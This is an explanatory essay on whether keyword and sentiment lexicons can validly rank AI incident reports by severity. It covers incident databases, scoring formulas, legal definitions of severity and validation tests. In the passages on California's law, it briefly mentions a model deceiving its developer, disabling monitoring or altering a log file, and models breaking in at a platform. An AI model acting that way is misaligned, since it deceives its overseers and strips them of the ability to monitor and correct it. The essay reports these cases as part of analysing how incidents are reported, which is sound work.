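# Can keyword lexicons validly triage AI incident reports for severity and risk?

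## What are AI incident reports, and how does a keyword lexicon score them?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. For example, a medical transcription tool might write a false claim of drug use into a patient's record. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet. Several organisations collect public reports of both, and lawmakers have begun to require companies to file reports. The people who receive these reports have to decide which to read first.

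Triage means choosing which reports get attention first, or at all, before anyone has read them closely. The choice is usually meant to reflect severity, which is how bad the harm was, judged by its consequences and not by the report's tone. Sometimes it is meant to reflect risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. One low-effort method uses a lexicon (also called a dictionary), a fixed list of words or phrases, with or without weights. A computer searches each report for the listed terms and calculates a score, which the user treats as a sign of severity. Whether the score does indicate severity depends partly on what the reports contain and partly on how the score is calculated.

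### What arrives in the queue

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue launched in 2020 and maintained by human editors. Each entry gathers one or more third-party reports, which make up most of the database's text. The editors add a title, a short description, a date and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents backed by over 3,000 reports. By September 2026 the entry numbers had reached 1697.

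The reports vary in source and subject. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's front page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) carried a prosecutor's press release about a police officer who had tracked a woman and her partners, an Australian broadcaster's story about the transcription tool, and a German-language article from a Swiss news site about a man who stabbed three five-year-old boys and who, according to the indictment, had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. All three are allegations or court matters that the editors pass on. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. It also counts "near harm" events as incidents, so some AIID incidents are hazards in the sense used above. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from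 General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies on software, whereas AIID relies on editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models pick out the incidents and hazards, then write a title, a summary and a severity label for each from up to three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the facts. One record counts as an incident on the ground that it describes real job losses, even though its machine-written explanation calls the information "unverified and anonymous". A lexicon applied to these summaries scores a language model's paraphrase of news articles, which may use different words from the originals.

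AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is a third public collection with a broader scope. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues there in September 2024. These include smog from a data centre's gas turbines, which they do not consider an AI incident. Each entry has many coded fields (country, sector, technology, purpose) but no summary field, so a lexicon can score little beyond the headline unless someone retrieves the linked stories.

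Agarwal and Nene also compared the fields of AIID and AIAAIC and found that neither had one for severity. Anyone who wants to check a lexicon against these collections therefore has to get severity ratings from somewhere else. The nearest thing in AIID is a separate scheme for classifying harms, and Paeth and colleagues reported that it covered only 214 of the 750-odd incidents.

The same editors note that outsiders often don't know when a harm began, how many people it reached or which component failed. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. The faulty algorithm's start date is unclear, the damage has no obvious end, and the scandal could be counted as one incident or thousands. News stories about self-driving cars can also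 cover several crashes without the details needed to tell them apart. No method of scoring text can recover facts the writer did not have.

Laws require some company filings. The European Union's AI Act requires developers and deployers to report "serious" incidents to national authorities, and Colorado passed a law in 2024 with a reporting duty for algorithmic discrimination. A company knows which version of its system was running and has the logs, so it can supply technical detail that a journalist lacks. It also has legal and commercial reasons to describe even a death in flat language. User complaints come from the person affected and are often only a few lines long. That person knows the harm first-hand but knows little about the system, and has no reason to sound calm. If one lexicon scores both kinds of report, its scores will reflect this difference in style as well as any difference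 in harm it detects.

### Why people reach for a word list

Triage is most needed before curation. The OECD pipeline examines about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, each a cluster of articles, and keeps very few (its documentation gives both 10 and 30 a day as the average). After similar filtering, AIID added 148 entries between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). One person can read that many entries in three months, but nobody can read 1,000 clusters of articles every day. Even a curated database can fall behind. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog in AIID's review queue of submissions about harms that had not yet happened.

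A lexicon avoids the expense of labelling training examples, and it is fast because it does little more than look words up. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), who introduced the widely used sentiment lexicon VADER, reported that their program scored a body of text in a fraction of a second on an ordinary laptop, while a machine-learning model of the time could need hours if it had to be trained first. They also stressed transparency. Anyone can open the list, see why a text got its score, and add or delete a word. The same text and list also give the same score every time. Whatever newer methods can do, transparency and repeatability are valuable to a regulator that may have to defend its priorities in public.

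None of these advantages concerns accuracy. Hutto and Gilbert themselves complained that researchers often used sentiment lexicons "with little regard for their actual suitability to the domain".

### Four ways to turn words into a score

The simplest program **flags** a report if it contains at least one word on the list. It doesn't use the weights, and ten matches count the same as one. *How we do things with words* (Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues, 2019) discusses a study of Reddit that measured hate speech in a similar way, by the presence of particular words, and calls the measurement imperfect but necessary. Longer texts are more likely to be flagged. If a listed word appears for reasons unrelated to harm once in every thousand words on average, a 20-word title has about a 2% chance of a false match, and an 800-word article has about a 55% chance. The program also matches words by spelling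 alone, so an English list that contains "die" would flag the Swiss article on the stabbing, and nearly every other German article, because *die* is a German word for "the".

**A weighted sum.** Here each listed word has a weight, and the program multiplies each weight by the number of times the word occurs and adds up the results:

S = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

where w is a word's weight and n its count. Word order has no effect on S, which is why specialists call this a "bag of words" method. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, scores text in this way with VADER's word list. Its announcement, GDELT Project's *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM*, warns that the features which depend on word order, such as negation, are switched off. A weighted sum has no ceiling, so a long report can outscore a short one by repetition alone.

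LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a commercial program that psychologists have used for decades. It scores a text on a category, such as positive emotion, by dividing the number of matching words by the total number of words. In LIWC's *How It Works*, for example, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% on that category. The current version has over 100 categories, and a word can belong to several. It also reports a few summary measures, including an emotional tone score from 1 to 99, on which scores below 50 count as more negative.

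Dividing by length removes the advantage of long texts but puts them at a disadvantage instead. One "died" makes up 5% of a 20-word summary but only 0.2% of a 500-word article. LIWC's developers acknowledge that the program misreads individual words, such as counting "mad" as anger in "he's mad for her". They argue that occasional errors have little effect on the overall score because a happy writer will use several positive words and few angry ones. For this reason, they advise scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words. The argument is fair for a writer's mood, which affects word choice throughout a text, but it applies poorly to severity, because the deciding fact may appear in a single word and many database titles and summaries are near or below the minimum length.

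VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning) scores text using a weighted sum of its words' valence, meaning how positive or negative they are, adjusted by rules for grammar. Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the roughly 7,500 entries whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Good" has a valence of 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The raters judged each entry's sentiment without context and were not asked how much harm it implied.

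The program then adjusts each valence by looking at the neighbouring words. The version in NLTK, a free toolkit for language processing, appears in Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, and it works as follows:

- An intensifier such as "extremely" directly before a listed word pushes the valence 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" pulls it 0.293 back. The effect shrinks to 95% if the modifier stands two words before and to 90% if it stands three words before.
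- A negator such as "not", "never" or "without" among the three preceding words multiplies the valence by −0.74. The sign flips and the strength drops by about a quarter.
- If the text contains "but", everything before it counts half and everything after it counts one and a half times.
- Capital letters add 0.733 to the strength of a word when the rest of the text is not in capitals, and each exclamation mark adds 0.292 to the total, up to four marks.

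Finally the program adds the adjusted valences to get s and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to +1:

compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

In vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, "The book was good" has one listed word, so s = 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √18.61 = 0.4404, which matches the printed output. In "At least it isn't a horrible book", from the same example, the negator turns −2.5 into +1.85 and the score is 0.431, so a book that merely isn't horrible scores almost as high as a good one. The cutoff for calling a text negative overall also varies. The 2014 paper uses −0.05, while vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives −0.5 as a typical value. A text whose only listed word has a valence of −2 scores −0.46, which is negative under the first cutoff but not the second.

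Long texts also tend to get extreme scores, because the sum s grows with the number of words while the constant 15 stays fixed. Once s is well above 4 in size, the score is close to −1 or 1. If a text with a steady, mildly negative tone adds −1 to the sum every 30 words, its score is −0.25 after 30 words, −0.79 after 150 and −0.98 after 600, although no sentence is more negative than the first. A larger sum always gives a larger score, so ranking reports by compound score is the same as ranking them by raw sum, with the same bias towards long texts.

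VADER's own demonstration splits longer texts into sentences and scores each one. This helps with the drift, but the obvious way to combine the scores is to average them, which hides a fact stated in only one sentence. If one sentence scores −0.61 and 29 others are neutral, the average is −0.02, which the 2014 cut-off would class as neutral.

### One list, three sentences

A toy lexicon of five words shows how these choices affect the score. The words are "died" (weight 3), "killed" (3), "disastrous" (2), "horrifying" (2) and "slammed" (1). The VADER-style column turns these weights into negative valences and applies the NLTK rules.

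| Sentence | Flag | Weighted sum | Share of words | VADER-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient did not survive. | no | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Users slammed the horrifying, disastrous chatbot outage. | yes | 5 | 43% | −0.79 |
| No one died. | yes | 3 | 33% | −0.61 |

Every method ranks the death last because the first sentence contains no listed word. VADER's negation rule doesn't change its score, because "not" has an effect only near a listed word. The second sentence scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, although it describes only an inconvenience. The third reports that there was no death but still gets the full weight for one, even under VADER's rules, because NLTK's list of negators omits "no". The same list includes "despite", so VADER scores "despite the horrifying injuries" as mildly positive.

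An editor could easily fix some of these errors by adding "did not survive" as a phrase with weight 3 and "no" to the negators. But each fix covers only the wording that somebody thought of, and writers can report a death in many other ways ("succumbed to her injuries", "the family is suing for wrongful death"). The three example sentences are invented, so they can't show how often the lexicon would make such errors on real reports. Finding that out requires counting its errors on reports that people have already judged.

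### How to count the errors

Recall is the share of severe reports that a method flags. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are truly severe. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-severe reports that the method flags. Some studies combine recall and precision into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

Recall means little without the other figures, because a method that flags everything has perfect recall. *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (Deb, Lerman and Ferrara, 2018) used sentiment scores from hacker forums to forecast attacks on two companies. In December 2017, a LIWC-based signal from one forum caught all 13 malware events at the first company but produced 80 warnings, a precision of 0.16.

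Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of reports in the queue that are truly severe. If 50 of 1,000 reports were severe, a lexicon with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate would flag 40 of them, along with 190 of the other 950, so about 17% of the flagged reports would be severe. If 200 of the 1,000 were severe, the same lexicon would flag 160 of them and 160 others, and its precision would be 50%. A lexicon with high precision on a curated database full of serious cases may therefore have much lower precision on a raw feed of news or complaints, even though its word list is the same.

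These measures need a yes-or-no answer, and severity usually comes in grades, such as minor, moderate, serious and fatal. For grades researchers often use weighted kappa, which measures the agreement between two raters on an ordered scale, corrects it for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In symbols,

κ = 1 − (Σ w·o) / (Σ w·e)

where each sum runs over every possible pair of ratings, o is how often the pair occurred, e is how often it would occur by chance, and w is the penalty for the distance between the two grades, commonly that distance squared. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters because severe reports are rare. Two raters who each mark 95% of reports as minor, entirely at random, will agree on about 90% of them, and their kappa will be close to zero.

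## What must a severity score measure to be valid?

All of these error counts depend on someone's earlier judgment of which reports are severe. That judgment depends on how severity is defined, and the definitions in use differ on which harms count, how bad they must be, and whether anyone must have been hurt.

### What makes one harm worse than another

The OECD's definitions draw on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists eleven dimensions of harm from that review. Five of them, or close variants, matter most for triage: the type of harm (such as physical, psychological or financial), its magnitude for each victim, the number of people affected, whether it is reversible, and whether it has happened or only might.

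An incident can rank high on one of these dimensions and low on another. A leak of a million email addresses affects many people slightly, while a leak of one woman's address to a violent former partner could get her killed. A wrongly suspended account may be restored the next day, but a child who spends years in foster care because of a faulty fraud algorithm cannot get those years back.

They also appear in text in different ways, which matters for a word list. Type and magnitude often have their own vocabulary ("fracture", "bankrupt"). The number of victims usually appears as a numeral, and the scoring methods described above give "3 patients" and "3,000 patients" the same score. Reversibility may be missing from the first report because nobody knows yet whether the harm can be reversed.

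Risk depends on likelihood as well as severity. A report of a single event gives little evidence of how often such events occur, so even a perfect severity score would be only one of the two components of a risk score.

### How institutions draw the line

The OECD grades actual harm at three levels. An AI incident leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, to disruption of critical infrastructure, or to violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. A serious incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms, though infrastructure disruption must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope with its own resources.

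The categories are broad. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, rights violations include hate speech and damage to a person's reputation, and harm to property includes financial loss. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide when harm becomes serious, a judgement they call highly context-dependent. They add that several small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. A program that scores reports one at a time cannot detect this.

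The EU AI Act has a single severity threshold. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined. The rights clause doesn't contain the word "serious", so on its plain wording one unlawful rejection by a hiring tool would count as a serious incident.

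Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) narrows the meaning of serious harm to health and infringement of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), serious harm to health covers life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, conditions that require or prolong a hospital stay, and medical treatment to prevent any of these. For fundamental rights, A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that only significant, large-scale infringements are reportable, and gives examples from recruitment and credit scoring. Under the guidance, harm to one person's health can therefore be serious enough to report, whereas an infringement of rights must affect many people.

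The reporting duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes hiring and credit-scoring tools. The European Union's AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept that date but postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It is unclear how many reports the duty will produce before those rules start.

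The EU AI Act gives regulators little help in deciding which incident reports to handle first. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the word "any" before the four outcomes implies no hierarchy among them. Every incident that meets the definition is already "serious", and the law does not rank a death above a power failure or a mass rights violation. The reporting threshold is also open to dispute. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", and that the Act was not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing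 AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

California's law is narrower. It concerns "frontier" models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as enacted in September 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury
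- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law describes as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

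The first three categories require harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. The fourth category does not require it. A report in that category could be undramatic, stating only that a model altered a log file, an engineer noticed, and nobody was hurt, but it would still belong near the top of the triage queue.

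The table applies the wording of these definitions to four invented cases, leaving aside the question of which companies each law covers.

| Case | OECD | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's dosing tool causes one death | Serious incident | Serious | Not critical, unless one of the four kinds applies |
| A credit-scoring tool unlawfully rejects thousands of applicants from poor districts | Incident, probably serious | Serious, if the draft guidance's test of scale is met | Not critical |
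| A doctor spots a false entry by a transcription tool before it affects treatment | Hazard | Not serious | Not critical |
| A frontier model deceives its developer and disables monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Hazard, possibly serious | Not serious, unless one of the four outcomes follows | Critical, if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

All of the definitions are based on what happened, or could happen, to people and things, and none mentions how alarming the account is. They otherwise disagree, so how well a lexicon measures severity could depend on which definition is used. For example, a list full of words for injury and death would suit the first three Californian categories better than the EU's rights clause.

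### Thirteen harms and one total

Definitions with a threshold sort reports into two or three groups. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents from the AI Incident Database on a finer scale. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm with five levels each, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and a language model assigns the levels. One incident can have a level in several categories. Ten of the categories come from an earlier taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The scale leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

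An incident's rating is therefore a set of 13 levels, one for each category. The taxonomy contains no rule for combining them into one number, and no statement that a given level is equally bad in every category. A weighted lexicon produces one number for every report, so whoever sets the weights has to supply that rule, usually without noticing.

Suppose incident A causes only level 3 physical harm, while incident B causes level 2 privacy harm and level 2 financial harm. If the levels are scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, A totals 3 and B totals 4, so B ranks first. But the levels only give an order, and scoring them 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 preserves that order too. A then totals 100 and B totals 20, so A ranks first. Statistical methods can't determine which scoring to use, because the choice depends on how many moderate harms someone thinks are as bad as one grave harm, and on whether a privacy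 harm should count as much as an injury.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity scores for AI harm are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and that people can more safely judge which of two harms is worse than by how much. They therefore avoid numerical scores and use rankings to measure how far each type of harm is concentrated at particular levels of severity. In their data, political and physical harms were the most concentrated. The measure helps a policymaker who is choosing between types of harm, but it doesn't tell a clerk which report to open next. They also warn that labels such as "minor" or "severe" can be too coarse to distinguish a life-threatening misdiagnosis from slightly biased advertising.

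A lexicon's designers could avoid a single total by keeping a separate score for each type of harm. Someone would still have to decide how to divide reading time between the resulting lists, but that decision would be explicit.

### What "valid" means

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with concepts, such as anxiety, for which no definitive measurement exists to check a test against. It proposes spelling out what the concept implies, such as which groups should score higher and which other measures should agree, and then checking whether the scores match these predictions. Severity is a concept of this sort. Deaths can be counted, but no instrument gives the true severity of a wrongful arrest. The evidence that a severity score is valid therefore comes from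 several kinds of checks.

*Measurement Validity*, by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), divides measurement into steps. Researchers narrow a broad concept, such as severity in all its everyday senses, to a specific definition, then choose an indicator for that definition and use it to score each case. For a lexicon, the definition might be the EU's, the indicator a weighted count of listed words, and the score 5 for a particular article. Separating the steps distinguishes disputes about the definition, such as whether reputational damage is severe, from disputes about validity, such as whether the word count ignores reputational damage when the chosen definition includes it.

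In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described how a measure can fail by leaving out part of a concept or by picking up things that don't belong to it. The toy lexicon above did both, since it missed "did not survive" and gave points for "slammed". Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. VADER might therefore be a valid measure of sentiment in a film review but not of harm in an incident report.

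Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that such systems often rely on things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and infer them from something observable, such as income. Some of the unfairness people find in these systems comes from a mismatch between the two. A triage program that infers severity from vocabulary makes the same kind of inference, and a mismatch there would be unfair to victims whose injuries have no distinctive vocabulary.

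### Tests a lexicon could fail

The first check, for content validity, needs no data. An evaluator lists every type of harm in the chosen definition of severity, then looks for words in the lexicon that would detect each one. The toy lexicon fails because it has two words for death and three for outrage, but none for privacy, discrimination, money or infrastructure.

A longer list may fail in less obvious ways. "The system ranked applicants over 50 lower" describes age discrimination using only ordinary words, because the harm lies in how the words relate. Adding "discrimination" to the list would catch only the reports in which someone has already alleged it. The weight given to each type of harm also matters. If a list has 80 terms for injury and three for privacy, a privacy report will seldom score high enough to reach the top, however serious the breach.

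A **known-groups** test checks whether cases that everyone agrees are grave outscore cases that everyone agrees are trivial, as they should if the score measures severity. Cronbach and Meehl's example was a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which earlier researchers had checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Researchers can test a lexicon by pairing every fatal case with every trivial one and counting how often the fatal case scores higher. With 20 cases of each, there are 400 pairs, and random scores would put the fatal case higher in about 200 of them.

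This is an easy test, and a lexicon that fails it is of little use. Passing it is weaker evidence than it seems, since a list containing "died" is bound to do well on reports that contain "died". The comparison is more informative when both groups involve the same type of harm (such as a catastrophic data breach and a trivial one) or when the cases come from the middle of the scale, where most triage decisions are hard.

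**Agreement with careful coding.** Trained people rate a sample of reports against a written definition of severity, without seeing the lexicon's scores, and the analyst checks how closely the two rankings match. The raters should have more information than the lexicon, ideally the full set of articles and any official findings. If they read only the same 20-word summary, both they and the lexicon may miss what it omits.

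Language model ratings already exist in bulk and could be used as a substitute, but the MIT tracker team describes its own as indicative and in need of further validation. A lexicon's agreement with them would show only that it matched another automatic reading of the same text.

A severity score should not change with a report's tone, length or outlet if the facts stay the same. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. The most direct test is to rewrite one report as a tabloid story, a company filing and a complaint, keeping the facts constant, and compare the scores.

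Analysts can also test it statistically, with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely the score follows severity among reports of similar length:

r = (r_sv − r_sl · r_vl) / √((1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_vl²))

Here r_sv is the correlation between score and severity, r_sl between score and length, and r_vl between severity and length. Suppose the score correlates 0.40 with severity and 0.70 with length, and that severity and length correlate at 0.50 because journalists write more about serious events. The partial correlation between score and severity, controlling for length, is then 0.05 / 0.62, or about 0.08. Nearly all of the score's correlation with severity would come from report length, and sorting the reports by length alone would work better (0.50 against 0.40).

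The most convincing evidence for a severity score would be that it predicts how severe incidents turn out to be. Researchers could test this by scoring each report on the day it arrives, then checking whether the high scorers prove worse once a court, regulator or hospital has established the facts. The test requires the original text and a later, independent judgement of severity. The OECD monitor's severity labels can't serve as that judgement, because its pipeline generates them when it adds an event, and it collects articles for only about four days. If a victim dies in the third week, the label may still reflect an injury.

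California's scheme could in principle provide better material. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and may amend the report when it learns more, which would give pairs of early and later accounts. But the law exempts these reports from public-records requests and provides only for anonymised, aggregated annual summaries from January 2027, so outside researchers could not run the test, although the state's Office of Emergency Services could.

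If investigators in a prediction study follow up only high-scoring reports, the lexicon will appear to miss almost nothing, because nobody learns whether the low-scoring reports involved serious incidents. The study must also follow up a random sample of low-scoring reports.

### When the human ratings are unreliable

Most of these tests compare the lexicon with human judgement, and people often disagree about severity (later evidence will show by how much). Disagreement limits what a validation study can find. The standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is

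observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not error. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the score has no random error. Even a perfect score could then correlate only √0.6 = 0.77 with the ratings, and a score with a true correlation of 0.50 would appear to have one of 0.39. Averaging two such raters raises the reliability to 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.87, provided that their errors are independent.

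The effect on recall can be larger. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are truly severe, and a human coder recognises 90% of those but wrongly marks 5% of the others as severe. The coder labels 90 + 45 = 135 reports as severe. A method that flagged exactly the 100 truly severe reports would match 90 of those labels, so its measured recall would be 67%, entirely because of the coder's errors.

Random errors in human ratings tend to make a good method look worse than it is, but errors that raters share with a method make a bad one look better. If raters are swayed by words like "horrifying", they will agree with a lexicon that counts such words, and both will be wrong about the same reports. Adding more raters of the same kind won't help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. Clear definitions, fuller evidence and later findings protect better against shared errors.

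### The case for a rough ranking

A defender of lexicons can reply that these standards suit a scientific instrument, while triage only needs to put the worst reports nearer the front. It doesn't matter whether a report that scores 10 is twice as bad as one that scores 5. The order of the top reports hardly matters either, since somebody will read them all. In an understaffed office, the realistic alternative may be to read reports in the order they arrive.

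A lexicon could improve triage even if its score does not measure severity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are severe and staff can read only 100. Reading 100 at random would find five severe cases on average. If the lexicon's 100 highest-scoring reports included 20 severe cases, staff would find four times as many by reading those instead. They would still miss 30, but that would be a poor reason to return to random reading, which would miss 45 on average.

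This is a good argument, and it shifts the question from what the score means to which cases it finds. Its weak point is that a lexicon's misses are not random. Suppose that 30 of the 50 severe cases involved physical injury and 20 involved privacy or discrimination, and that all 20 cases the lexicon found were injuries. Random reading would have found about three injuries and two of the others. The lexicon finds far more injuries but none of the others, so every month people with privacy or discrimination complaints would be worse off than if the office had no triage.

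The defence therefore needs less evidence than a claim to measure severity would. It still requires measuring recall for each type of harm, at the number of reports staff can read, and comparing it with the recall of simple alternatives such as ordering reports randomly or by length.

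## What happens when lexicons are run on AI incident reports?

Two research teams ran sentiment lexicons on thousands of reports about AI and published their results in 2026. One team scored incident records from the OECD's monitor, and the other scored posts by users of a companion chatbot. The results show which reports the lexicons would rank first in triage, though neither team was trying to build a triage tool.

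### Most records of harm score as positive

Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni (2026), in *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, analysed 3,494 records from the OECD monitor. The records ran from January 2014 to October 2024 and averaged about 150 words. The researchers combined each record's title, summary and "concept" tags into a single text, which they scored with VADER and LIWC.

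VADER classified 61.2% of the records as positive, 36.7% as negative and 2.1% as neutral, with a mean score of +0.19. Every record was in the monitor because it described a harm or a hazard. An office that read only the records classified as negative would have skipped 2,212 records.

One or two words can decide whether a 150-word text is labelled positive. The team used a cut-off of +0.05, which a text passes once its adjusted word weights add up to about 0.2. A score of +0.19 corresponds to a total of about 0.75, less than half the weight of the word "good".

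The way the team prepared the texts may also have affected the scores. They converted everything to lower case, stripped special characters and removed common words using NLTK's standard list, which includes "not" and "but". They do not say whether VADER scored the original or the cleaned texts. If it scored the cleaned texts, most or all of the capitals, negations and uses of "but" that its rules depend on were missing.

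### The order of the topics

Average scores differed widely by topic. The team sorted the records into 25 topics with a method based on BERTopic, which groups texts with similar vocabulary. These were the two lowest-scoring and two highest-scoring topics:

| Topic | Records | Mean VADER score | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety and YouTube | 102 | −0.326 | 67.6% negative |
| Self-driving cars and Tesla | 198 | −0.140 | 57.6% negative |
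| ChatGPT and generative AI | 200 | +0.586 | 85.0% positive |
| US government AI | 94 | +0.633 | 87.2% positive |

This works as a rough known-groups test. Most people would expect records about endangered children and car crashes to describe worse harm than records about government policy, and VADER gave the first two groups lower scores. So the order at the two extremes looks right.

The scores of individual records are less encouraging. About 33 of the 102 child-safety records and 84 of the 198 self-driving records did not score as negative. No more than 30 of the 200 ChatGPT records scored as negative. If any of the other 170 described a grave harm, triage by VADER score would have put it towards the back of the queue. The 185 deepfake pornography records can't have averaged lower than −0.14, because Raghupathi and colleagues name child safety and self-driving cars as the most negative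 topics.

Topics are also a poor substitute for severity. A self-driving record may describe a death or a dented bumper, and triage has to distinguish the two. A topic's average score doesn't show whether VADER can do that. Some difference between topics was almost inevitable, because the topics group texts with similar words and VADER scores words. Putting every record that contains "Tesla" first and every record that contains "ChatGPT" last would produce much the same order.

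VADER called most records positive, but LIWC's emotional tone scores for the same records averaged below 50, the negative side of its scale, in four categories: discrimination (28.4), physical harms (32.1), misinformation (38.2) and privacy (45.6). The two programs use different scales, and these categories cover only about 60% of the records, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they show that the choice of lexicon could change whether a typical record appears positive or negative.

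An office that sorted records by LIWC tone would tend to read those about discrimination before those about physical harm, and those about privacy last. That may be the right order for these records, but the tone scores can't establish it, because accounts of discrimination may contain more words that LIWC counts as negative.

Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. Its yearly counts add up to 1,770 records before 2022, but its period totals include only 1,288 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The paper reports a 4.6-fold rise in the monthly rate after the release, but the rates it gives, 12.0 and 95.9, differ by a factor of eight. It also describes a box plot in which the median sentiment is about zero and the negative scores are outliers. The plot cannot show the VADER scores described above, because more than 60% of those were positive and over a third were negative.

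The topic averages don't depend on the mismatched counts. The team also sorted the records into three broad clusters, and the size-weighted average across these clusters matches the overall mean of +0.19. Still, someone should repeat the analysis before relying on the exact numbers.

### Why a report of harm scores above zero

Raghupathi and colleagues call the positive scores surprising and conclude that they probably reflect journalistic convention "rather than objective harm assessment". The monitor draws mainly on news reports, regulatory documents and technical analyses, and seldom on victims' own accounts. Journalists try to write balanced, factual accounts even of terrible events.

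That caution is sensible, but the team does not follow it entirely. They mention the topic's "uniquely negative sentiment" when introducing their proposals for compulsory simulation tests and 24-hour crash reporting for self-driving cars. If tone reflects journalists' habits, it shouldn't count as a reason to regulate one technology before another.

Journalistic convention explains why the scores aren't strongly negative, but it doesn't fully explain why they are positive. A text with no emotional words would score zero, and hardly any of the records were neutral, so something must have added positive weight. Some of it could have come from quotes in balanced reporting, where companies promise to protect their users, and some from the ordinary vocabulary of AI.

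Writing about AI almost always includes the word "intelligence", and often "security", "safety" and "trust". VADER's ten raters judged each word without context, so they would probably have rated all four above zero. In an incident report, however, "artificial intelligence" is only the name of a technology, and "security" may appear because security failed. Suppose a report's words for harm add up to −5, which gives a score of −0.79. If "intelligence" had a weight of 2 and appeared three times, the total would rise to +1 and the score to +0.25.

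The concept tags could have made this worse, because VADER would score a tag such as "artificial intelligence" or "computer security" as if a journalist had written it. Raghupathi and colleagues did not publish scores with and without the tags, so the size of any effect is unknown.

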